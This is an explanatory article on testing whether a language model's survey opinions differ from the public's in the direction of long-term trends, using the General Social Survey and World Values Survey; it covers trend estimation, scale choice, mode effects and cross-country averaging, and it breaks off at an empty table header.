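# Measuring whether a language model's opinions follow long-term trends in public attitudes

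## What does it mean for a model's opinions to follow a trend?

Public opinion surveys that repeat the same questions over decades show how attitudes to subjects such as gender roles, religion and gun control have changed. Researchers now ask these questions of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the answers with the public's. Most of these comparisons measure how close a model is to the public at one date. A less common kind tests whether the model differs from the public in the direction public opinion has been moving. For example, if support for a policy has been rising for thirty years, a model that supports it more than today's public does differs in that direction. A model follows the trend when it differs from the public in this way across many questions.

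Researchers measure the answers a model gives and call them "opinions" for convenience. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that give survey questionnaires to models, and treats "attitude" and "opinion" as synonyms. Neither word has to imply that the model believes anything.

People ask this question for different reasons. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, see societies' long-term shift towards liberal values as evidence of moral truth, and they would want to know whether a model is further along in that shift. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* finds such a shift in the United States, where 62 percent of the variables it covers were more liberal in recent birth cohorts (people born in the same span of years) than in the oldest ones, and only 5 percent were more conservative. Some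 researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, worry that models trained on the writing of one period will entrench that period's values. This worry is behind ProgressGym, a set of tests on moral change that draws on historical texts. Others want to know whose views a model expresses. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, treat that as a question of governance as well as science, since hundreds of millions of people use these systems daily and some social scientists propose them as cheap substitutes for human survey samples.

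### The two surveys

The General Social Survey (GSS) covers the United States. The sociologist James A. Davis developed the idea in 1971 at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. He wanted to monitor social change every year and make the data available to any interested researcher, free and without delay. According to NORC's *About the GSS*, the Russell Sage Foundation and the National Science Foundation backed the plan, and the survey began in 1972. NORC ran it almost every year until 1994 and has run it about every two years since, most recently in 2024.

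Each early round aimed for 1,500 respondents and reached between 1,372 and 1,613. In 1994 NORC moved to two samples of that size per round, which together reached just under 3,000 people. The 2006 round reached 4,510, and the main sample in 2024 was about 3,300. The combined file for 1972 to 2024 holds 75,699 records. "The public" here means adults living in households who can answer in English or, from 2006, in Spanish. It excludes people in institutions.

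An item is one survey question with fixed wording and answer options. The GSS has a "replicating core" of items that NORC asks regularly, including questions on women's roles, confidence in institutions and gun control. Since 1988, NORC has given many core items to a random two-thirds of each sample so that it can follow more trends within an interview that already lasts about 90 minutes. NORC's *What's New in 2024* describes a general policy of not altering existing questions, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in the public. According to the same document, some of the movement since 2018 may instead come from changes in how the survey is conducted. The GSS was mainly a face-to-face survey up to 2018, but NORC ran the 2021 round mostly online because of the pandemic and mixed interviews with web questionnaires in 2022 and 2024.

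The World Values Survey (WVS) covers many countries, in less depth than a survey of one country could. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981, and it grew out of the European Values Study. Each wave, or round of the survey, takes several years because national teams collect data at different times. The first wave, from 1981 to 1984, reached 13,586 respondents in 10 countries, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 1981-1984, Wave 1* (2021). The seventh, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries and territories. Across all seven, the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024) lists 442,473 respondents in 306 national surveys from 108 countries and territories, or roughly 1,450 people per survey. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and its organisers plan to finish it in 2026.

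One WVS item asks whether "when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women". *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) uses it to follow American attitudes through waves 2 to 7, from 1990 to 2019. Not all items last that long, because the organisers keep questions that proved informative and drop others to make room. National teams translate the English master questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks. When an item is repeated, countries that took part before reuse their earlier translation. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites this reuse as a reason to trust comparisons over time.

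Both surveys are repeated cross-sections, in which each round asks a new sample of people the same questions. A panel re-interviews the same people, as the GSS also did with some respondents between 2006 and 2014. A repeated cross-section can show that the average opinion has moved, but not that any particular person changed their mind, because the average can also move as older people die and younger people reach adulthood.

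The GSS has surveyed one country about 35 times. The WVS covers many countries but has surveyed each only a few times, and many of them only once or twice. Daryani and colleagues found 40 countries in wave 7 that the WVS had surveyed at least three times since about 1999. Only 14 of those had taken part in all four waves of the period.

### Level and direction

A model's opinion profile is its answers to a set of items, with one number or distribution per item. Given the survey results, one can do two quite different things with a profile, as an invented item shows.

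Suppose pollsters have asked people for thirty years whether cities should close their centres to cars, and the share answering yes has risen steadily from 40 to 60 percent. Researchers ask two models the same question many times. Model A answers yes 70 percent of the time and Model B 50 percent.

Level agreement is how close a model's answers are to the public's at one date. The two models tie on that measure, since each is 10 points from the public. But Model A's answers match where the public would be in fifteen years if the rise kept its pace, and Model B's match where the public was fifteen years ago.

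A model's offset on item $i$ is $m_i - p_i$, where $m_i$ is the model's answer and $p_i$ is the public's current average on the same scale. Model A has an offset of +10 and Model B has an offset of −10. The trend vector lists the estimated change in public opinion on each item over a stated period, and its entry for the car item is +20. Directional agreement is the extent to which a model's offsets point in the direction public opinion has been moving. Model A's offset has the same sign as the trend, unlike Model B's.

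A model that matched the public perfectly on every item would get the top score for level but have no direction, because every offset would be zero. A model could also differ widely from the public on every item and still agree in direction. The sign depends on the item's own scale, not on whether a position is left-wing or right-wing. If support for car-free centres had been falling, for example, Model B would be the one leaning with the trend. Directional agreement compares the model with past changes in public opinion and doesn't predict whether they will continue.

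One item is weak evidence that a model's opinions follow a trend, so we need to look at many items together. If a model's answer differs from the public's, it must differ either in the direction of the trend or against it, and by chance alone it would differ in the trend's direction half the time.

### OpinionQA as a level comparison

The best-known early study of models and opinion polls measured levels of opinion rather than trends. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, the largest with 178 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). For each question, they took the probability the model gave each answer letter,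 excluded refusals, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They compared the resulting distribution with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

For the comparison they needed a distance that respects the order of the answers. If every human respondent picks "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" has missed by less than one that always picks "not at all". The 1-Wasserstein distance captures this. It is the smallest total amount of shifting, counted in steps along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. The study's alignment score between distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$ is

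$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of answer options. With four options the greatest possible distance is three steps, so in the example the model that always says "a fair amount" scores 2/3 and the model that always says "not at all" scores 0. Identical distributions score 1.

Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Further training on human feedback, which is meant to make a model more useful and agreeable to people, seemed to widen the gap. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, scored 0.772 for agreement with very conservative respondents and 0.768 with very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, scored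 0.661 and 0.711, so agreement fell with both groups, but more with conservatives. All nine models also matched some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and those over 65.

These systems are old, and their scores do not carry over to current ones. The method has held up better, but it does not measure whether a model's opinions move with the public's. In the car example, with two answer options, Model A and Model B both score 0.9 because the formula measures how far a model is from the public but not in which direction. It also uses only one set of human answers per question, so the score does not reflect how public opinion has changed. The finding about liberals does not show whether models follow trends either. It locates a model relative to political groups, and a liberal lean would match the direction of public change only on questions where the public has been moving in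 a liberal direction. The lean was also uneven, since the same generally liberal models gave conservative answers on religion.

Comparing a model's answers with surveys from several dates does not necessarily show whether the model is behind or ahead of public attitudes. Daryani and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues that scored models against waves 5 to 7 of the WVS. For the five countries that the models matched well, the match was best at the most recent wave. This is some evidence that models reflect fairly recent attitudes in those societies. But if three waves of the car item had come out at 40, 50 and 60 percent, a model answering 58 and a model answering 70 would both be closest to the latest wave, even though the first is behind it and the second is ahead.

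### Leaning, describing and forecasting

Three questions about models and trends sound much alike and need separate tests.

Directional agreement means that a model's own answers lean in the direction of the trend. The natural test is to give the model the item as a respondent would see it, with no country, year or character to play, and look at the offset. The result can depend on the method used, since Ma and colleagues cite studies in which different prompts, or different ways of extracting the answer, gave different results for the same model. One popular method asks for a verbalized distribution, in which the model states a percentage for each answer option as text. Daryani and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that it reproduces human answers more accurately than repeated sampling or the probabilities of answer letters. That is a good reason if the aim is to reproduce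 human answers, but a model that states percentages for "a population of adults", as in one of their prompts, is describing other people, and those percentages may differ from the answer it would give when asked directly.

Daryani and colleagues tested whether models can describe how a society changed, which is a question about knowledge. They asked four recent models how the people of a named country would respond to ten WVS indicators, sometimes with no date and sometimes for the year of a particular survey, and compared the trend in the answers with the trend in the surveys. They distinguish "snapshot alignment", placing a society correctly at a recent date, from "change alignment", getting the direction, speed and any reversals right. This is similar to the distinction between level and direction, but it concerns how accurately a model describes a society. A model could describe sixty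 years of falling church attendance without error and still give devout answers when asked for its own views.

Forecasting is different again, because the model must predict results that nobody has yet seen. NORC has invited households to a 2026 round of the GSS, and the eighth wave of the WVS is under way, so such tests are possible now. The model must have finished training before the results came out, since otherwise it may be repeating figures from its training data. A model can also forecast correctly even if its own answers don't lean in the direction of the trend, because extending a straight line through past surveys is often enough.

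A single model's results could differ across the tests. Model B might correctly report that support on the car item rose from 40 to 60 percent, and correctly predict 61 percent for the next survey. Its own answer would still be 50, on the side that public opinion has been moving away from for thirty years.

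## How is a trend estimated from one country's repeated survey?

The General Social Survey is a good source for a trend vector because NORC has asked Americans some of the same questions for half a century. Each entry in the vector depends on the choice of items, weights, scale and period, and some of these choices can reverse its sign.

The sociologist Hout (2020) made these choices for 276 variables in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*. A year later he extended the work to 283 variables in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*. He wanted to describe American society, but most of his decisions also apply to testing language models.

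### Choosing items and fixing the high end

Most GSS items can't show a trend because NORC asked them too rarely. Of the roughly 3,700 questions that *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee 2023) took from the survey, 60 percent appear in only one round and another 17 percent in only two. Hout kept only questions that NORC had asked at least four times over at least twenty years. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so two rounds can't show whether a line describes the change well. A long span helps separate lasting change from a mood that passes in a few years.

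For the 2021 paper he also dropped questions about parents, spouses and siblings, and set aside background traits such as gender and race. This left 312 questions, and combining some of them into scales gave 283 variables. Of these, 224 are opinions or attitudes. Most of the others are behaviours or circumstances, such as reading a newspaper or being retired, which a test of a language model would leave out.

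The rule also affects which subjects the trend vector covers. As Hout points out, the GSS was developed in the early 1970s and covers the controversies of that time more thoroughly than later ones. A trend vector built from it therefore covers sex, race and free speech more thoroughly than climate change or immigration.

The survey must also ask the same question of the same kinds of people each time. Tom W. Smith listed more than 40 slight changes in wording or context that can distort a GSS series. Until 1978, for instance, interviewers did not ask Black respondents some of the questions about race. Hout starts those series in 1978 so that a change in who answered does not look like a change of opinion.

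The analyst then decides which answer counts as the high end of each item. The raw coding is inconsistent. "Strongly agree" has the highest code on some items and the lowest on others, and "never" has the highest code for church attendance. Hout reversed about 30 variables to make them easier to read. The choice is arbitrary but must be the same for the public and the model. Reversing an item for both changes the sign of both the slope and the model's offset, so whether they match stays the same. Reversing it for only one turns a match into a mismatch.

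### From answers to a slope

No survey reaches every kind of person equally well. The GSS has interviewed too many women in most years, for example, and too few people born abroad. Weights correct for this by letting some respondents count for more than others. If $y_i$ is 1 when respondent $i$ gives the high answer and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that person's weight, the estimated share in round $t$ is

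$$\hat p_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Wells, Seeskin and Ihde (2024), in *Post-stratification Weights for GSS 1972-2022*, describe the weights that NORC now recommends. Their procedure adjusts the weights to match census figures on one characteristic at a time, such as age, sex, education, race, region or country of birth, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them. The weight called WTSSPS is for series that start before 2004, and WTSSNRPS is for series that start in 2004 or later.

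The choice of weights usually makes little difference to opinion trends. Wells and colleagues compared their new weights with the old ones on 179 variables. After they excluded the characteristics used to build the weights, the estimates for fewer than 1 percent of answer categories differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in an average year. But weights cannot fully correct for a change in who may take part. For example, they cannot recover the opinions of people who spoke only Spanish in 1990, because NORC did not yet interview them.

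With a share for each round, the analyst fits a straight line. Its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(\hat p_t-\bar p)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average survey year and $\bar p$ the average share. The invented item on closing city centres to cars shows how this works. Suppose pollsters asked it four times, ten years apart, and found 40, 48, 51 and 60 percent in favour. The slope is 0.63 points a year, or 6.3 points a decade. The four results miss the line by between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

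Those misses determine the standard error, which measures how far the slope might be off by chance:

$$SE(b) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t e_t^2/(T-2)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}}$$

Here $e_t$ is the miss in round $t$ and $T$ is the number of rounds. For the car item, the standard error is 0.8 points a decade. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 2.9 to 9.7 points a decade, because four rounds are too few to estimate well how much results scatter around the line. The direction of the trend is clear, but its speed is uncertain. An item asked only four times, Hout's minimum, will often give an estimate at least this uncertain.

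An analyst can also fit the line to individual answers instead of round averages, but ordinary software then wrongly treats 60,000 respondents as 60,000 independent pieces of evidence about the trend. A war or a recession can shift everyone's answers in a round together, so the number of rounds matters more than the number of people, and the standard error should account for that. Sampling error within each round matters too. With 1,500 respondents, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points even under simple random sampling. The GSS samples people in geographic clusters, which usually makes the standard error larger.

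### Percentage points, standard deviations and log-odds

GSS items have anywhere from two to seven or more answer options, so their raw slopes are not comparable. Converting the slopes to one of three common scales allows comparison.

Percentage points are the easiest to read, but they require the analyst to reduce each item to two sides, such as agree and disagree, which discards the difference between agreeing and strongly agreeing. Standard deviations keep that difference. The analyst divides the change in the average answer by the typical spread of answers among respondents, which puts a five-point scale and a yes-or-no question in the same unit. Hout uses this scale for most of his charts but notes the drawback that popular and unpopular positions both have an average of zero.

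Log-odds take the ratio of people who give the high answer to people who don't, and then its logarithm:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A four-point rise has quite different sizes on the three scales, depending on where it starts. The table uses the standard deviation at the midpoint of each rise.

| Change in the share | Percentage points | Standard deviations | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
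| 2 to 6 percent | 4 | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| 48 to 52 percent | 4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 94 to 98 percent | 4 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

A rise in support from 2 to 6 percent triples the number of supporters, and a rise from 94 to 98 percent cuts the number of opponents by two thirds. Both changes are the same size as a rise from 48 to 52 percent when measured in percentage points, but about seven times larger when measured in log-odds.

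A straight line fitted to percentages can also go below 0 or above 100. This happened for some groups when Hout used ordinary regression to chart life events such as marriage and retirement by year and cohort, so he switched to logistic regression, which fits the line in log-odds. Log-odds always convert back to a percentage between 0 and 100.

Log-odds magnify noise as well as change when a share is near 0 or 100 percent. With 1,500 respondents, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.05 when half the public agrees and 0.18 when 2 percent does. A share of exactly 0 or 100 percent has no finite log-odds. Such shares are rare in national surveys, but a language model may give the same answer every time. Kim and Lee cite several studies in which models' answers varied much less than those of real respondents. The usual way to keep the log-odds finite is to add a small constant, such as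 half a response, to each answer's count before taking the ratio.

The scale hardly matters if a test uses only the sign of each slope. Dividing by a standard deviation can't change the sign, and log-odds rise whenever the percentage does, although lines fitted to a series that rises and falls can occasionally slope in opposite directions on the two scales. The scale matters when a test gives larger trends more weight. Evenly divided items dominate on a percentage-point scale, while a log-odds scale gives nearly unanimous items more influence.

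### Hout's results

Hout was wary of straight lines. Theory predicts that attitudes will often follow curves, and he advises using linear models "with caution, if at all". His regressions instead give every survey year its own coefficient, and every birth cohort too:

$$Y_i = a + \sum_t b_t\,\text{Year}_{it} + \sum_j c_j\,\text{Cohort}_{ij} + u_i$$

There were 32 surveys but 118 birth years. A larger set of categories can explain more variation just because it has more categories, so he grouped the birth years into 32 cohorts, most of them three years wide in the 2020 study. He then fitted the model with survey years only, with cohorts only and with both, and compared $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in answers that each version explains. The net contribution of cohorts, for example, is $\sqrt{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{years}}}$. He repeated this with controls for characteristics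 such as gender, race, education and region.

In both studies, differences between cohorts exceeded changes within them for 69 percent of variables. The two largest attitude changes in the 2021 paper concerned gay marriage and the civil liberties of a hypothetical gay man. Responses on some of the most disputed political subjects barely changed: abortion ranked 237th of 283 for total change, gun regulation 251st and party identification 261st. A trend vector is therefore of little use for several of the questions that people most associate with political bias in language models.

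$R^2$ measures how much a variable changed but not in which direction. To find the direction, Hout compared averages at the two ends of the data. The latest cohorts are the tenth of respondents born most recently, and the earliest are the tenth born first. He defined late and early survey periods the same way.

Hout then classified each variable as liberal or conservative by standardising it and regressing it on respondents' political views, which the GSS records on a seven-point scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". A negative coefficient means that liberals score higher, so he classed those variables as liberal and those with positive coefficients as conservative. He treated variables with coefficients between −0.03 and 0.03 as having no political lean. The coefficients ran from −0.28, for having voted for the Democrat in the last presidential election, to 0.29, for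 having voted for the Republican. A trend counts as liberal if a liberal variable rose or a conservative one fell.

| Direction of change | Opinions, between cohorts | Opinions, within cohorts | All variables, between cohorts | All variables, within cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More liberal | 62% | 51% | 60% | 48% |
| More conservative | 5% | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| No trend | 7% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
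| No political lean | 26% | 26% | 29% | 29% |

The 62 percent in the paper's abstract is for opinions and attitudes, and the figure across all variables is 60 percent. The "all variables" columns cover 282 variables rather than 283 because Hout used the item on political views to classify the rest. Neither the between-cohort nor the within-cohort figures describe a trend vector exactly, because a slope fitted to the round averages combines change within cohorts with cohort replacement, in which younger people take the place of older ones.

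The rule avoids relying on the researcher's own sense of what is liberal. It produces some unexpected results, such as counting falling confidence in banks as a liberal trend and falling confidence in the press as a conservative one. But it gives each variable one lean for the whole half century, even though the link between ideology and politics grew stronger over that time. The correlation between party identification and political views rose from 0.21 in the 1970s to 0.51 in recent years.

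Among the opinions with both a political lean and a change between cohorts, more than nine in ten moved in a liberal direction. A model that leaned liberal on everything would therefore match the direction of most of these changes without following any particular trend. This is a problem for scoring directional agreement, even though the score itself doesn't need the political labels.

### The choice of period

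The estimated speed of a trend can depend heavily on which years an analyst compares. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* reports that support for legalising marijuana was 20 percent when the GSS first asked in 1973, 17 percent by 1987 and 67 percent in 2018. Support rose by an average of about 1.0 percentage point a year from 1973 to 2018, but by about 1.6 points a year from 1987 to 2018.

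| Period | Change in support | Points per decade | Log-odds per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1987 | 20 to 17 percent | −2.1 | −0.14 |
| 1987 to 2018 | 17 to 67 percent | +16.1 | +0.74 |
| 1973 to 2018 | 20 to 67 percent | +10.4 | +0.47 |

If a model favours legalisation more than the public does, a test run in the late 1980s would have shown it leaning against the trend, while a test using the same survey up to 2018 would show it leaning with the trend. The early fall in support is also small enough to be doubtful. With 1,500 respondents in each round, a three-point difference is only about twice its standard error, and the clustering of the sample would weaken the evidence further. However, Hout reports that support fell in all cohorts through the 1980s, which makes the fall more convincing.

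Support for the death penalty rose from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s and then fell back to roughly where it had started. A trend vector that stops in the mid-1990s therefore has a clear rise for this item, and one that starts then has a clear fall. A vector that covers the whole period gives the item a slope much closer to zero, even though opinion moved a long way in both directions.

Other series reversed faster. The share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on the military rose from 11 percent in the early 1970s to 60 percent in 1980, then fell again by the middle of the decade. Even James Davis, who founded the GSS, wondered in 1992 whether the liberal drift in American opinion had "plateaued". He could not have seen from his data that many trends would change direction in the 1990s or later.

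The right period depends on the claim, so an analyst would use the whole series to describe half a century of change and recent years to describe where opinion is moving now. The analyst should choose the period before looking at the model's answers, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the years that make the model match the trend. Reporting the result for two or three periods takes little extra work and shows whether it depends on the choice.

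### The move away from face-to-face interviews

The survey moved from face-to-face interviews to the web in 2021 and has used a mixture of the two since 2022, so any series that runs past 2018 includes these changes. The response rate also fell sharply in 2021. Kim and Lee put it at 17 percent, compared with an average of 72 percent for the survey.

People may answer a question differently on a screen than when an interviewer asks it. In *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, Tomova, Silverwood and Wright (2026) reviewed 90 experiments comparing survey methods and found generally small effects, typically below 0.2 standard deviations. The effects were larger for sensitive subjects and when only one of the two methods compared involved an interviewer.

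But trends can also be small. Hout found that acceptance of a close relative marrying a Black partner rose within cohorts by 0.33 standard deviations between 1996 and 2018. At that rate, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations from the change of method would equal about thirteen years of the trend.

NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* covers 163 variables. It classes 23 as likely to be sensitive to whether people answer online or in an interview, including the one on marrying a Black partner, and another 21 as needing further investigation. People who answered online expressed less confidence in Congress and medicine, and reported much less religious activity. The items on the death penalty and same-sex relations are classed as less likely to be sensitive, and NORC had not assessed the marijuana item. The classification is preliminary. People who complete the survey online differ from people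 who agree to an interview, so a gap between the two groups' answers may not be caused by the survey method.

In 2022, NORC also ran an experiment that randomly assigned households to be offered either the web questionnaire or a face-to-face visit first. It then offered the other method to everyone who had not responded in the face-to-face-first group and to a subsample of those who had not responded in the web-first group. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups' answers across 177 attitude variables. Among people who used the first method they were offered, 30 percent of the answer shares differed significantly between the groups. When the follow-up responses were included, fewer than 4 percent did, about what chance would produce. This suggests that the order in which NORC offers the two methods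 has little effect on the results. It doesn't settle whether a mixed survey is comparable with the face-to-face survey of 2018, because both groups included answers from both methods.

The preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* provides more direct evidence by weighting the web and interviewed respondents of 2022 and 2024 to the same demographic profile. Of 143 attitude items, the interviewed group was closer to the 2016 and 2018 results on 70 percent, and the web group was closer on 30 percent. Both groups answered in the same years, so a real change in opinion can't easily explain the gap between them, but part of it could still come from differences that the demographic weights miss.

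The new methods affect the slope more when the series is short. Suppose they lowered the reported share on some item by 5 points in 2021, 2022 and 2024 while opinion stayed the same. This would reduce the slope of a line fitted to all 35 rounds since 1972 by 0.5 points a decade. The reduction would be 1.4 points a decade if the series began in 1994, and 4.5 if it began in 2010. The slope of a short, recent series might therefore have the wrong sign. The same caution applies to late changes such as the reported fall in acceptance of same-sex relations in 2024.

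NORC asks researchers to warn readers about the new methods whenever they report results from 2021, 2022 or 2024. It also advises against analysing only the face-to-face interviews, because it designed the sample to work as a whole. A sensible approach is to estimate every slope twice, with data up to 2018 and with data up to 2024, and to treat items whose slope changes sign as doubtful. Another is to add a regression term that lets the whole series jump in 2021. This removes a constant effect of the new methods, but also any real change in opinion between 2018 and 2021.

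### Filling missing years with a language model

Many GSS items fail the rule of four askings, and one possible remedy is to estimate the missing years. Kim and Lee built a system to do this. It uses Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to turn the text of each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines these with numbers for each respondent and each survey year, learned from GSS answers, to predict the probability that a given person would have agreed in a given year. Averaging these probabilities over respondents gives an estimate for a round in which NORC didn't ask the question.

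Kim and Lee tested the estimates by hiding about a tenth of the question-and-year combinations at a time and predicting them from the rest. About 51 percent of the predictions came within 3 points of the true figure and 74 percent within 5. The system also tracked other organisations' polls on same-sex marriage in years when the GSS did not ask about it. For questions it had never seen in any year, only 17.5 percent of its estimates came within 5 points.

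Using the filled-in years to test language models, though, would be circular. If NORC asked an item only once, the system has to infer its trend from how other items moved, and it uses Alpaca to identify similar items from their text. Alpaca was trained on a large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and so were the models that researchers would want to test. If that writing links two subjects that the public treats separately, both the estimated trend and the tested model's answers can contain the same mistake. The comparison would count this as agreement with the public, when it would partly reflect similarity between two language models. Filled-in items would also repeat the movement of the items used to estimate them, so a hundred of them would provide much less evidence than a hundred measured trends.

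Kim and Lee considered a related worry, that the language model's training data might have included the survey results. They found no drop in accuracy for 2021, whose answers were too recent to be in that data. This is evidence against memorisation, but it does not remove the circularity, which arises even if the models learned only from similar text.

A system can also be accurate without capturing change over time. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers that represent survey years, the system's ability to rank agreeing above disagreeing answers barely fell, from 0.857 to 0.849 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Shuffling the numbers that represent questions lowered it to 0.509. Most of the system's accuracy therefore comes from information about which answers are popular and who tends to give them, and little of it depends on how opinion changed.

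Gaps between survey rounds can be left empty with little loss, because a fitted line doesn't need evenly spaced rounds. An item asked four times over twenty years can have a slope without any invented data. Kim and Lee compared their system with a simple logistic trend fitted separately to each item. The simple trend had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the system, but it could not be fitted to items with only one year of data. The system can add the most for those items, but its estimates for them also depend most on the language model.

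## Is there one trend across countries?

The simplest estimate of a worldwide trend, a line fitted through the average answer in each wave of the World Values Survey, can have the wrong sign because each wave covers a different set of countries. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared countries with one another wave by wave, using 11 countries for the first wave, 48 for the third, 37 for the fourth and 52 for the seventh. If the countries that join are more religious than those already in the survey, the average becomes more religious even if nobody has changed their mind.

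### Estimating change within each country

Suppose pollsters in Country A start asking in 2000 whether city centres should be closed to cars, but pollsters in Country B don't start until 2010. The table gives the percentage in favour.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | Slope per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 64 | 68 | +4 |
| Country B | no survey | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Average of the countries surveyed | 60 | 42 | 47 | −6.5 |

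Support rose in both countries, but the trend line through the pooled averages falls by 6.5 points a decade. The fall comes entirely from Country B joining the survey.

The remedy is to estimate the slope within each country and then average the slopes:

$$\bar b_i = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_{c=1}^{C_i} b_{ic}$$

Here $b_{ic}$ is the slope for item $i$ in country $c$, and $C_i$ is the number of countries where the item has been asked at least twice. In the example, the average is +5 points a decade. Country B's low starting level no longer affects the result, because each slope is calculated within one country.

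Many researchers instead fit a single regression with a separate intercept for each country and one shared slope. With samples of equal size, that gives +4.4 points for the example. Country A counts for more because its surveys span twenty years, compared with ten for Country B. Both figures are defensible. Researchers also have to choose whether to count every country equally, which gives Andorra as much weight as India, or to weight countries by population, which lets a few large countries largely determine the result.

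Averaging also reduces noise, which is considerable when a country has only two surveys. With 1,450 respondents in each, a share near 50 percent has to move by about 3.6 points for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, even under simple random sampling. Many real changes between consecutive waves are smaller than that.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Researchers who compare many countries often summarise each country's values as a point on a map developed by Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, and the political scientist Christian Welzel. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the map's axes as the two major dimensions on which the world's cultures differ.

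One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes traditional societies as stressing ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, and as rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The other axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities, gender equality and a say in political decisions.

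Position on the traditional axis depends mainly on five indicators: the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, acceptance of abortion, and whether children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination. The five for the survival axis are happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, acceptance of homosexuality, and whether people put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government.

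A statistical method called factor analysis turns these ten indicators into two scores. It finds combinations of questions that account for much of the variation in the answers, and gives each question a weight on each axis. A respondent's score on axis $k$ is roughly

$$s_k = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{jk}\, z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the standardised answer to question $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is that question's weight. The country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. According to a description of the map hosted by KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, the two dimensions explain more than 70 percent of the variation between countries in the ten indicators. They also held up when researchers added 23 countries to an earlier analysis, as *Exploring the Unknown* reports.

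The map summarizes differences between countries well, but it is a poor substitute for a trend vector. Because it reduces ten numbers to two, a country's answers can change in many ways without moving its point. If people in a country became prouder of it and more accepting of abortion, the point might not move, since the first change is traditional and the second secular. A trend vector would record both changes. The 70 percent also refers only to differences between countries on the ten indicators, not to change within countries. Opinion on a subject such as the death penalty could move a long way everywhere without appearing on the map. A single point also doesn't show how divided a country is, which is why the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* treats maps of individual respondents as a complement to maps of countries.

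The axes also depend on the choice of questions. Jackson and Medvedev looked for the main dimensions in 40 items and found that the first explained 65 percent of the variation and the second 15 percent. The first was linked to secular values and to what Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group and overlap with self-expression. In this broader set of items, a single dimension captures much of what the map separates into two axes.

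*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the map by asking each to answer the ten questions as "an average human being" or a similar person. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. These distances measure level, like the OpinionQA scores. One could measure direction by checking whether the model lies on the side of a country's point towards which the country has been moving, but that check yields only two signs, one for each axis, which is very little evidence.

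### A global profile of moral change

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful source for a worldwide trend vector with one entry per item. It estimates the direction and speed of change on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. Eighteen of the issues come from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and fifteen come from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which also repeats its questions in many countries.

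The researchers reduced every item to two sides. On the ten-point scale for whether something is justifiable, for instance, they counted 7 to 10 as yes and 1 to 4 as no, and dropped 5 and 6. They then fitted a multilevel logistic regression, which estimates change in log-odds for all the issues together:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y_{icj}=1) = (\gamma_{00}+u_{0j}+v_{0cj}) + (\gamma_{10}+u_{1j})\,\text{time}_{cj}$$

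Here $y_{icj}$ is the answer of person $i$ in society $c$ on issue $j$, and time is in decades. The term $v_{0cj}$ gives each society its own starting level on each issue, which deals with the composition problem. The sum $\gamma_{10}+u_{1j}$ is the worldwide rate of change for issue $j$. The table shows some of these rates.

| Opinion | Survey | Societies | Change in log-odds per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
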